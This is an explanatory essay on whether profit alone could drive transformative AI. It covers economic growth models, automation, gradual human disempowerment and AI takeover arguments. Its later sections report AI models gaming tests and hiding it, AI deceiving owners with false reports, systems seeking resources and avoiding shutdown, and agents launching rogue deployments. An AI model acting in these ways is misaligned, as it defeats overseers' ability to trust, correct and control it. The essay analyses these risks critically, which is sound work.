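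These calculations hold fixed the amount of work done in other tasks, which understates the gain if displaced workers can move into them. Suppose AI takes over cognitive work that earns 40 percent of income, and everyone who did it becomes as good a nurse or electrician as the people already in those jobs. The remaining tasks then have two thirds more workers. At an elasticity of 0.5, output rises by 178 percent instead of 67 percent. Many office workers could not make that change, or would need years to, so the medium-term gain is probably between these figures.

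### What automation has contributed so far

Jones and Tonetti used the task model to estimate how much American growth came from automation. They split growth in total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts. One part is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, together with any improvement that helps people and machines alike. The other is how much faster machines improve than people do, multiplied by capital's share of income, since better machines help only with the tasks that machines do.

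Total factor productivity in American private business grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that capital received 35 percent of income on average. Multiplying the two figures gives a contribution from machines of about 1.3 points a year, slightly more than all of the growth, so people and everything else contributed roughly nothing. In their example, a college graduate today who had to invert a matrix or write an essay without a computer would probably not do it much better than a graduate of 1950.

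To make this split they had to know how fast machines had taken over tasks. Official statistics don't show this, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. It listed 150 essential tasks for each industry and estimated what fraction of each task machines did at different dates. By its estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, and each year they took over a little under 2 percent of the tasks that people still did.

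Jones and Tonetti then imagined that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving the machines they already used. Harvesters would have become faster and cheaper, but clerks would still have done the accounts by hand. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, because ever cheaper machines would have been doing the same limited set of tasks. The economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth. Growth therefore depends on firms finding new tasks for machines as well as improving them.

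The 87 percent figure is sensitive to the elasticity. It falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5, which would mean that productivity had shrunk. The figure depends even more on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast tasks moved to machines. If the true rate were half that estimate, the method could establish only that machines improved 0.1 points a year faster than people, and the guaranteed loss would be about 3 percent of growth. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this estimation step the weak link in their results and said they planned to improve it.

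If the estimate is roughly right, it partly supports the profit claim, because firms trying to cut costs produced most of the growth in productivity since 1950, with no AI pursuing goals of its own. But it also weakens the claim, because those firms automated nearly half of all tasks in private business over that time, and growth in income per person never rose lastingly above 2 percent a year. More automation at the same pace would therefore not transform society.

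### Two simulations of the future

AI could raise the pace by automating research. In the second half of their paper, Jones and Tonetti simulate the loop between output and research described in the previous section, with machines gradually taking over tasks in both.

In one simulation, the historical pattern continues, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth speeds up, but it reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. Over the next 75 years, income follows almost the same path whether people keep 3 percent of the tasks forever or machines eventually do them all.

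In the other simulation, machines for every kind of work improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Infinite income is impossible, so the equations no longer describe a real economy at that point. The simulated economy starts with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the actual American rate, so the United States has not yet been on this path. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something between them.

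The paths differ because of a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. It is approximately

Φ = (p + x/(1 − σ)) ÷ g

where p is the yearly rate at which people improve, x is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth rate of the economy. With p at 0.5, σ at 0.3 and g at 3, an automation rate of 1.7 percent a year gives a Φ of about 1, and a rate of 4 percent gives about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, even when people always keep some task, provided that their share of tasks shrinks towards zero.

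Jones and Tonetti's full calculation for the historical pattern gives 0.95, just under the threshold for explosive growth. At that value, growth still eventually climbs to 19 percent a year, so even their slow simulation ends in a transformed economy, after a very long delay.

The results have changed as they have revised the paper. In January they found that output would be 4 percent above trend after twenty years and 19 percent above it after forty. Jones showed new simulations in May 2026, when version 0.5 of the paper also appeared. Growth on the slow path was 3.0 percent, almost the same as the 2.9 percent in the March version, while growth on the fast path reached 13 percent, up from just under 10. The prediction of slow change therefore looks robust if automation continues at its old pace, but whether it will is the main point in dispute.

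### Whether the weak links will last

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, disagrees with Jones. In a reply, he predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He accepts the mathematics of Jones's model and says the model should produce the same forecast under his own assumptions. His main assumption is that robots will match a typical person at general physical labour by around 2030.

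Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. He argues that the elasticity no longer matters once no human task is a weak link. He also objects that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another.

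The elasticity would still matter, because McCluskey expects energy and similar limits to become the new weak links. But these limits would be looser than the limit on labour, because an economy can build power stations but can't manufacture people. The larger problem is his evidence about robots. He cites measurements by the research organisation METR, which show AI systems completing longer and longer tasks, and claims that the trend carries over to physical work. But METR measures mostly software tasks, and a robot also needs hands, motors and batteries, and has to avoid hurting anyone. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car. Cars drove themselves across a desert in a government competition in 2005, but more than twenty years later humans still do most of the driving.

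McCluskey accepts that people might keep a few jobs, such as looking after dementia patients, but says growth doesn't need those jobs. That is true if growth means more factories and power stations, but less true if it means better lives for people who want care from other people.

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real firms choose what to work on. The tasks that hold back the economy are scarce, so they earn high returns, as Jones himself points out. If unlimited AI did all cognitive work and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were below 1, the remaining tasks would receive all the income, and anyone who could automate one of them would have an enormous market. To profit from this, investors would move money and engineers from tasks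 machines do well to tasks they do badly.

This would shorten the delay, but nobody knows by how much. High returns have attracted engineers to self-driving cars for years without making the problem easy. Coey also notes that AI might make research itself more efficient, and that a model fitted to the last forty years can't reflect what people have learned about AI in the last three to five. He concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than modeling them. Jones and Tonetti cite economists, including Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek, whose models show that automating both production and research could make growth explode. Under the condition on Φ, this can happen while bottlenecks still exist, as long as they shrink fast enough.

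### Automation that saves almost nothing

Weak links limit what even excellent automation can achieve, and much automation is not excellent. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technology "so-so" when it is just good enough to replace workers but barely more productive than they are. Their examples include automated telephone menus and self-service checkouts.

The insurer from the first section has claims handlers who cost 3 dollars per case. Suppose a vendor offers software that settles a case for 2.85 dollars, 95 percent of the handlers' cost. The insurer buys the software because it handles 1,000 cases a day and would save 150 dollars. The handlers lose 3,000 dollars a day in wages. If the software uses 2.85 dollars' worth of computers, electricity and engineers' time for each case, the economy gains only 150 dollars a day. If firms automated a fifth of all work on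 the same terms, output would rise by about 1 percent, while a fifth of workers would have to find something else to do.

The profit motive could lead firms to automate a great deal of work without making society much richer, because a firm compares its own costs and will lay off a worker to save 5 percent as readily as to save 90. Whether that counts as transformative is debatable. It would change many people's lives, but total economic growth of 1 percent would be far less than the growth of the Industrial Revolution.

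Automation can save the buyer little and still produce a large gain for society. If the software costs 10 cents a case to run and the vendor charges 2.85 dollars because it has no competitors, the insurer saves only 15 cents. But the vendor makes 2.75 dollars in profit, so the economy gains nearly the full cost of the handlers' work. Automation is so-so in the proper sense only if the software is expensive to run or develop, or does the job badly.

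So-so automation may also be temporary. If machines keep improving 3.6 points a year faster than people, as they have historically, the cost of software would fall from 95 percent of the wage to half the wage in about 18 years. At the computer industry's rate of improvement, this would take less than seven years. Most automation would look so-so on the day a firm adopts it, because the savings come later.

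### Two estimates from 2024

Acemoglu has used the task model to forecast how much AI will add to American total factor productivity over ten years. He estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 percent of those tasks within the decade. Experiments with AI tools suggested that it would save about 27 percent of a task's labour cost, or about 14.4 percent of its total cost. Multiplying 20 percent, 23 percent and 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments involved tasks that were easy for AI to learn.

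The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and repeated the calculation with others. According to Jones and Tonetti, Aghion and Bunel got 0.7 percentage points a year, which is more than 7 percent over the decade. Both estimates use the same method, which multiplies three numbers, so making each number a little over twice as large is enough to produce the tenfold difference. For example, if AI can affect 43 percent of tasks, 50 percent of those are profitable to automate, and the saving is 31 percent, the gain is 6.7 percent.

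The 23 percent is probably the most doubtful of Acemoglu's numbers. It comes from a study of computer vision, a technology that firms often had to train for each use at their own expense. A firm can apply a general language model to many tasks without training one itself. The study also estimated which tasks would be profitable to automate at the prices of the time, and later price cuts would add to them.

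Fixed costs still matter, though. Suppose a piece of software saves an insurer 2 dollars a case but costs 100,000 dollars a year to adapt to the insurer's own rules and records. An insurer that settles 1,000 cases a day, 250 days a year, saves 500,000 dollars and buys the software. One that settles 50 a day saves 25,000 dollars and doesn't. *AI and Scale* (2026) includes such costs in a model of computer vision and projects that 23 percent of American firms will have automated with it by 2035. Because these are mostly large firms, they account for 60 percent of employment. Small firms can therefore delay automating for a long time without slowing the economy much.

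Neither forecast amounts to transformative change. Under Aghion and Bunel's estimate, American growth would rise from about 2 percent to under 3 percent a year, which would make for an excellent decade by historical standards. Both calculations date from 2024, when most AI tools answered questions or drafted text, and both cover only ten years. Neither includes AI that invents new products or does scientific research, the possibility that matters most to people who expect explosive growth.

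### From capability to adaptation

The weak link that is slowest to improve may be the way people organise their work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, centre their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) on this idea. By "normal" they mean that AI, however important, will spread as electricity and the internet did, with people in control.

They distinguish four stages. Researchers first develop a capability, such as a model that can read and write legal documents. Companies then turn it into products that are reliable and convenient enough to use. After that, people and firms adopt the products and learn what they are good for. Finally, organisations, professions and laws adapt to them. Progress at the first stage can be extremely fast without speeding up the last, where most of the economic benefit arises.

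The insurer might install software that settles a claim in one minute instead of six, but if a manager still approves payments once a week, customers won't get their money any sooner. To benefit fully, the insurer would have to change its approval rules, retrain its staff, satisfy its auditors and perhaps persuade a regulator. A better model might help with some of this work, but the insurer would still have to get it done.

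Factory electrification is the standard historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a central shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. The blog survival8 (2026) recounts a talk in which Jones said factories had to reorganise physically to do this. Narayanan and Kapoor add that firms also had to change how they hired, trained and managed workers. Productivity statistics showed little effect until about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station.

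The profit motive was present throughout those forty years. An owner with a working steam engine and a building designed for it had good reason to wait, since replacing them would have cost more than he stood to gain. Firms can be slow to adopt new technology because they want profit, and it often spreads only as old equipment wears out or new firms replace old ones.

AI might spread faster than electric motors did. Firms already have computers and internet connections, and a vendor can deliver an improved model to millions of customers in a day. Coey suggests that economists model some AI as digital workers. A firm that hires a remote accountant doesn't redesign its offices, and if an AI system could do everything she does, from reading emails to asking colleagues for missing receipts, the firm would have to reorganise little more than it would for her. This is the best reply to the comparison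 with electricity, but it depends on firms being able to trust the software as they would an employee.

Accuracy alone doesn't make software trustworthy in that sense. Two programs could each settle 80 percent of claims correctly but fail in different ways. One fails only on claims with foreign documents, so the insurer gives those to people and lets the program handle the rest. The other fails unpredictably, so someone has to check every case, which eliminates the saving in the earlier example.

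In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan, Stephan Rabanser and other colleagues tested the reliability of 14 models on two sets of tasks. They scored whether each model gave the same result when it repeated a task, coped with small changes in wording or conditions, could tell when it was likely to be wrong, and avoided severe errors. Newer models were much more capable but only slightly more reliable. This supports the view that turning capability into products is a real obstacle. It doesn't show that the obstacle will last for decades, since companies have a strong incentive to sell reliable software and the tests don't cover models released after the first months of 2026.

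Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless expect AI to change society over decades about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They think many people's jobs will come to consist of directing and supervising AI systems. Jones thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and says a change that takes thirty years instead of five can still be large. He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but hasten its harms, because someone who uses AI to disable one essential system, such as a bank's computers, can do great damage immediately.

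Most people who hold this view dispute the speed of the change more than its eventual size. But speed matters to the claim that profit alone can drive the change, because investors need a larger return the longer they wait. An investor who wants 10 percent a year must get back $2.60 for each dollar invested if the revenue comes after ten years, but $45 if it comes after forty. If AI takes as long to pay off as the electric factory did, its developers may run out of willing investors well before their software transforms society. A slow change would also give governments, professions and unions decades to shape it, making profit one influence among several.

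## The view that markets alone could strip people of influence

Governments, professions and unions can shape a slow change only if they keep the power to do so. Several writers think competition would gradually take that power away. Like the founders of Mechanize, these writers expect firms to keep replacing people because it is profitable. But they think people could end up powerless, destitute or even extinct as a result, without any AI system trying to seize control.

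### An economy that serves nobody

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander gave an early version of the idea in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer. Then the company replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. An automated investment fund buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change could raise profits. If every company did the same, the economy would still grow and build mines, roads and factories, but it would have no purpose.

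Alexander saw a difficulty with this himself. The first companies had to sell to people, because there were no other customers. Later companies could sell to those companies, but the chain of customers should still end with a person who wanted something, and the chain of owners should end with people too. An economy that served no human wants would need a closed loop, such as a company that makes mining robots out of steel and another that uses the robots to mine steel. Nobody would have a reason to finance such a loop, so it would have to form by accident.

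He thinks a long chain of companies could also drift away from serving the person at the end. If each of a hundred companies put 1 percent of its effort into something its customer had no use for, only 37 percent of the effort would serve that person. As a real example, he cites a proposal to spend millions of dollars on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays in signals between the two markets. He is not sure whose needs that would serve. But customers usually stop paying when they can tell they are getting poor value, so large distortions would last only if people could no longer tell.

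Alexander did not expect this to happen, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before anyone had built an economy around it. His post describes what he would expect if progress were more gradual.

### Getting what you can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano suggests why customers and owners might stop being able to tell whether AI is serving their interests. Some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning relies on large-scale trial and error, so Christiano expects it to advance easily measured goals much faster than the others.

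An insurer, for instance, might set its claims software the goal of cutting costs without increasing complaints. The software could settle claims more efficiently, or it could word its letters so that people with valid claims give up and blame themselves. Managers who noticed could add a customer satisfaction survey, and the software might then learn to raise the score. Christiano thinks people could keep making such corrections for a while. As the system became more complex, they would need AI to make the corrections too, and would have to judge that AI by something measurable as well.

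Shareholders would have the same problem. They might own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while automated advisers placated them with false reports of their impact. Because people would really be getting richer for a time, they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

Profit is the measure of success in this scenario, but it also depends on a technical failure, because Christiano presents it as what would happen if researchers could not build AI that tries to do what its users want. The software in this half of his essay doesn't seek power, but it deceives its owners, so it isn't obeying them either. He may also underrate slow feedback. A family whose house burned down knows whether the insurer paid, and enough such families can bring in journalists, lawyers and a regulator. His scenario is most convincing where people can't check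 the outcome even years later, as with advice on how to vote.

### The production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put more weight on competition between firms. In 2020 he and David Krueger published a survey of ways AI could lead to human extinction, including the economic displacement of people by machines. Critch describes this displacement as a slippery slope from unemployment to extinction in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), where he also tells a longer story about what he calls the production web.

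The story begins when several technology companies sell a management assistant that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can run their teams and even settle disputes between employees. Firms that use it outperform their competitors, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

The most automated firms negotiate fastest and begin to trade mainly with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they no longer need supplies from outside the group. One of them develops an assistant that does engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years, most of the firms have replaced all their workers and given them generous retirement packages.

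At first people do very well, because the firms sell them many goods at very low prices. But ordinary banks are too slow for the firms' deals, so the firms switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace what the firms are doing. Board members can't tell whether the firms are serving people or just keeping them content. The courts don't help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

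By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten them, everyone depends on the factories, which are well defended. The companies no longer need to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

Critch retells the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand regular reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms. Those countries' economies boom, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance. All the versions end in extinction. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that the outcome does not depend on who carries out which step. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will get there no matter who leads.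 If competition works like that, shutting down one company or repairing one AI system would not prevent the outcome. But Critch wrote all the endings, so the retellings illustrate his idea and are not independent evidence for it.

The profit motive alone explains the story up to the point where the firms let their workers go. The rest of the story depends on failures of law and politics. Governments would have to tolerate payments they can't trace and compete for investment instead of agreeing on common rules. Even then, it is unclear why firms owned by human shareholders would destroy the air those shareholders breathe. Critch's explanation is that the firms' true objectives are large, opaque networks of parameters that developers trained to produce good business results. This sounds a lot like AI with goals its owners did not choose.

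One reader's review, published with the post, makes a similar objection, that most of the danger comes from the agency of AI systems and the story distracts from it. Another reviewer, who recommends the post to everyone he mentors, still thinks it exaggerates how efficient firms are. He argues that large companies can survive for a long time without adopting the best method, and that customers may rebel. The history of factory electrification supports him on the timing, though a slower version of the story could end the same way.

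### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the most complete argument for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these institutions cannot work without people.

A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and pay for labour has stayed around 60 percent for more than a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues say it is easy to overlook the influence people have because they are needed, since nobody has ever seen a society without it.

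They identify four incentives that would lead firms to give it up:

- Competitive pressure. A firm that insists on human approval loses business to rivals whose AI systems make better and faster decisions.
- Scalability asymmetries. An accountant needs years of training, whereas a firm can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers that run it.
- Governance gaps. Employers have to observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, and few equivalent rules or charges apply to software.
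- Anticipatory disinvestment. Students and employers who expect machines to take over an occupation stop investing in the skills for it, so employers end up with even more reason to buy the machines.

Competitive pressure and cheap copying follow directly from the wish for profit. Governance gaps exist because legislatures treat workers and software differently, and legislatures could change that. Anticipatory disinvestment depends on whether people believe the forecasts. The number of radiologists, for example, rose despite Hinton's advice to stop training them.

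Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of economic disempowerment, one of which is relative, meaning that people stay rich but lose most of their share of economic power. If the economy grew a thousandfold while humans went from controlling all of it to controlling 1 percent, people would be ten times as rich as before but would have almost no say in what the economy produced. Most activity might go into building computers for purposes unrelated to people.

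In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a household earns $3,000 a month and spends half of it on food, housing and energy. If its income doubled but the price of those basics rose fivefold, the household would need $7,500 a month for them and have only $6,000. Suppliers might also stop making goods that only people need, because selling to AI-run businesses would be more profitable.

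The relative kind is much easier to believe, since it requires only that machines' output outgrow what people own or control. The absolute kind also requires that people own too little land and capital to benefit from the higher prices, and that no government makes up the difference. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless think extinction is plausible. They quote a later estimate by Critch, who sees a 50 percent chance that people will gradually hand control of the earth to AI in a way that kills everyone, with the last deaths most likely in the 2040s. The estimate is his personal judgement, and none of the arguments here produces a probability.

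### How the loss could spread

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens whom employers no longer needed would rely for their income on a government that could fund itself without their taxes. The government might not need their cooperation either, if AI systems had replaced the soldiers and officials who can refuse an order.

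Companies would spend part of their growing profits on influencing the rules. The tobacco industry did this for decades through lobbying and advertising, even though it depended on people as workers and customers. So companies seeking profit can help cause the political failure as well as benefit from it. This is the strongest link between the economic and political parts of the argument, because it only assumes that companies keep doing what they already do.

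The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems could keep such beliefs going without human followers. Their example is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now imitate it after a few lines of prompting. This shows a cultural pattern spreading through machines, but people spread it first because they found it entertaining, developers now usually suppress it, and Kulveit and colleagues agree that it has done little harm.

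### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most sell oil. Kulveit and colleagues say that citizens who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. By contrast, they think South Korea and Taiwan became democracies within two generations partly because their rulers needed educated workers.

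Rudolf Laine and Luke Drago, whose criticism of the Mechanize founders appeared earlier, named the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that economists blame for poor government in oil states. They worry that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will lose the incentive to invest in people.

Some oil states do not fit the pattern. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the late 1960s and has remained one, which suggests that institutions can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens, if they are already strong enough. Kuwait has no personal income tax, and its ruling family holds most of the power, but the state gives its citizens free schooling and health care. They seem to be disempowered in the relative sense but not the absolute one.

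Pensioners are also a problem for the theory. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on them because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these governments still depend on the pensioners' children. Oil states also need human soldiers, engineers and foreign customers. A government with fully capable AI would need none of these people, so these cases may understate the danger.

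Oil income, though, may be easier for a government to control than profits from AI. A government can control an oil field by controlling one piece of territory, and the income usually goes straight to the treasury, whereas profits from AI could go to thousands of companies with millions of shareholders. The oil states are therefore a fair warning if a few companies or the state own nearly all the machines, but less so if ownership is spread widely.

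### Whether owners would stay in control

People who own shares will still have an income when their work is worth nothing, and they may be able to live on it without falling far behind owners who spend nothing. Suppose people own half of all capital, and automated funds that reinvest everything own the other half. Both earn a 20 percent return each year, but the people spend 1 percentage point of it and reinvest the rest. After 30 years the people would be about 185 times as rich and would still own 44 percent of the capital, so competition alone would take a very long time to push them out.

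Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership does not preserve power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy started the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. This is good evidence for relative disempowerment, but land was the wrong asset to hold. Someone with shares in every company would own part of the new industries as well as the old. The calculation's more serious weakness is that it assumes the law will keep protecting human owners. It also doesn't apply to the many people who own no shares, who would need the government to provide for them.

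Another objection is that firms need human customers. They do need customers, but a wealthy owner who orders data centres or rockets can keep many machines in use without employing anybody. Even if total spending held up as wages fell, which is uncertain, influence over what the economy produces could become concentrated in a small group of owners.

### Why people might let it happen

If AI systems obey their users, the users could tell them to stop. A company with obedient AI could automate completely, trade with other automated companies and grow as fast as any rival, and still spend the proceeds on whatever its shareholders wanted. The production web would work against people only if something stopped companies from serving their shareholders.

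Competition could end people's control over companies even if AI always follows instructions. Suppose an insurer takes in 100 million dollars a year, makes a profit of 3 million, and spends 2 million on a committee of people who review every important decision its AI makes. Its rivals abolish their committees and cut their prices by 2 percent. If the insurer matches the price and keeps its committee, its profit falls to 1 million, so the directors tell the AI to go ahead without review. Once every insurer has done this, each is back to a profit of 3 million, but people no longer control its important decisions. All the directors might have preferred to keep their committees, but any insurer that did so alone would have made 2 million less.

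Within a country, a law requiring every insurer to have a committee would solve the problem. Customers would pay 2 percent more, much as they now pay for audits and safety inspections. No legislature can pass such a law for all countries, and Christiano expects any state that slows down to fall behind rapidly. How far it falls behind depends on whether oversight takes a fixed share of output or slows growth. If oversight permanently uses up 2 percent of output, a cautious country will be 2 percent poorer than its rivals, which it can easily tolerate. If waiting for human approval cuts growth from 20 percent a year to 10, the country's economy will be half the size of an initially equal rival's within eight years. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the truth, and this matters more to the argument than whether the AI is obedient.

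Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for redistribution and human participation. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the harder companies will try to get around it. They also suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests fast enough to keep up with an automated economy. There is a reason to be less pessimistic than they are, because these delegates could help voters and governments cooperate by making agreements between firms or countries much easier to negotiate and enforce.

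Delay might make the change permanent. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said people would eventually be unable to reverse it, because by then almost everything in the world would be done by AI systems that did not want it reversed. Obedient systems would not resist, but people could still find reversal too difficult if they had forgotten how to run the power stations and farms themselves, and the companies that profited from the AI systems would lobby against it.

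The profit motive could plausibly remove most people from production and pay for much of the lobbying that follows. People would lose control of the state as well only if governments also failed to tax the owners, to protect people without property and to agree on rules with each other. Fear, rather than the profit motive, could cause some of those failures. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to hand decisions to AI partly to avoid falling behind rival states in defence. A general might, for example, stop requiring human approval because an enemy has done so.

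## The view that the AI's own goals would decide the outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a sufficiently capable AI would pursue its own goals rather than those of the people using it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. They argue that if any company builds such an AI with methods like today's, it will pursue goals that nobody chose, and everyone on earth will die.

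Profit matters in this account because it motivates companies to build the AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the book's online supplement, explains that laboratories are trying to make AI that takes the initiative because users want it and investors are excited about it. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that once a superintelligence exists, the buyer's purpose would not affect the outcome, whether the buyer was an insurer or a hospital.

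The AI's own goals would decide the outcome only if training gave it goals that its developers did not intend, those goals gave it a reason to take control, and it could succeed. People dispute all three premises.

### Whether training produces unintended goals

Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until its answers score well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. They then test the model to find out what else it does. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who had many children but produced people who use contraception.

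Their supplement gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. When users asked it for a program that would pass certain tests, it sometimes wrote one that just returned the expected answers, and some users reported that it hid what it had done. Neither Anthropic nor its customers wanted this, but training can easily encourage it. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 programming tasks, and 50 of them have faulty tests that no correct program can pass. An honest model can pass at most 950. A model that also tampers with the tests undetected can pass all 1,000, so training favours the tampering.

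Evolution is an imperfect comparison, because developers can inspect a model, correct it and train it again. They also have a commercial reason to do so, since customers don't want software that fakes its results. But this incentive applies only to faking that somebody notices. If retraining removes the obvious cases and leaves the well-hidden ones, the developer will sell a model that fakes results more often than it appears to.

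Cheating is also weak evidence of a goal. Claude may have had only a habit of taking shortcuts on hard tasks, not an aim it would pursue from one task to the next. Lasting goals that developers did not want are still mostly an inference, although unwanted behaviour is well documented.

### Whether most goals lead to a struggle for control

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different goals call for the same means, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom later named instrumental convergence. An AI system that aims to cure cancer and one that aims to make paperclips could both do more with more money and computers, and neither could do anything once switched off. If they plan far enough ahead, both have a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even though nobody gave them survival as a goal.

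This shows that resources are useful for most goals, but seizing them may still be a bad plan. Suppose a system can achieve 100 units of its goal by obeying its owners and 1,000 by taking control, but nothing if it tries and fails. If it maximises the amount it can expect to achieve, it will rebel only when its chance of success is above 10 percent. If its goal is to settle today's claims, and 100 units is the most it can achieve, it has nothing to gain by rebelling. And if training has given it a firm aversion to disobedience, it will obey whatever its chance of success.

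None of this is completely reassuring. A system that obeys because it would probably lose a conflict will behave well only until it is strong enough to win, so good behavior in today's systems is poor evidence of how stronger ones would behave. The aversion to disobedience would have to come from the same kind of training that produced the cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares could also be right even if that aversion rarely failed, because one failure would be enough in a system that could defeat everyone else.

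The premise that a system could do that is the hardest to test. An AI that wanted to get rid of people would at first need them to run its power stations and make its chips, and it might do better by trading with them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence would find methods that people can't foresee. That is possible, but a premise that relies on unforeseeable methods is difficult to check against anything that exists.

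In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. It expected the agents to become substantially better at this within months. The companies could withdraw silently at any point, and METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend.

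### Whether buyers want tools or agents

If AI that pursues no goals were as profitable as AI that does, companies could automate the economy without building anything that might take it over. Karnofsky, who wrote the definition of transformative AI used earlier, once thought this was the likely course. His model was a tool like Google Maps, which has no goals that deceiving people would serve. It works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driving to the user.

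The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that buyers will not settle for AI tools that only give advice. People would rather be taken to a destination than given directions, and would rather have a machine that makes money than one that recommends shares. Waiting for human approval also slows the machine down. If a person accounts for half the time a trade takes, faster software can at most double the speed of trading.

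Human involvement can even make the results worse. When chess players first teamed up with computers, they chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Gwern recounts that by about 2007, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake.

He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to study, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act, but this assumes that it declines when it should. Today's models learn much of what they know by predicting a fixed body of human writing, before any training on tasks, so acting may matter less to intelligence than he suggests. His economic argument is stronger, though he concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents.

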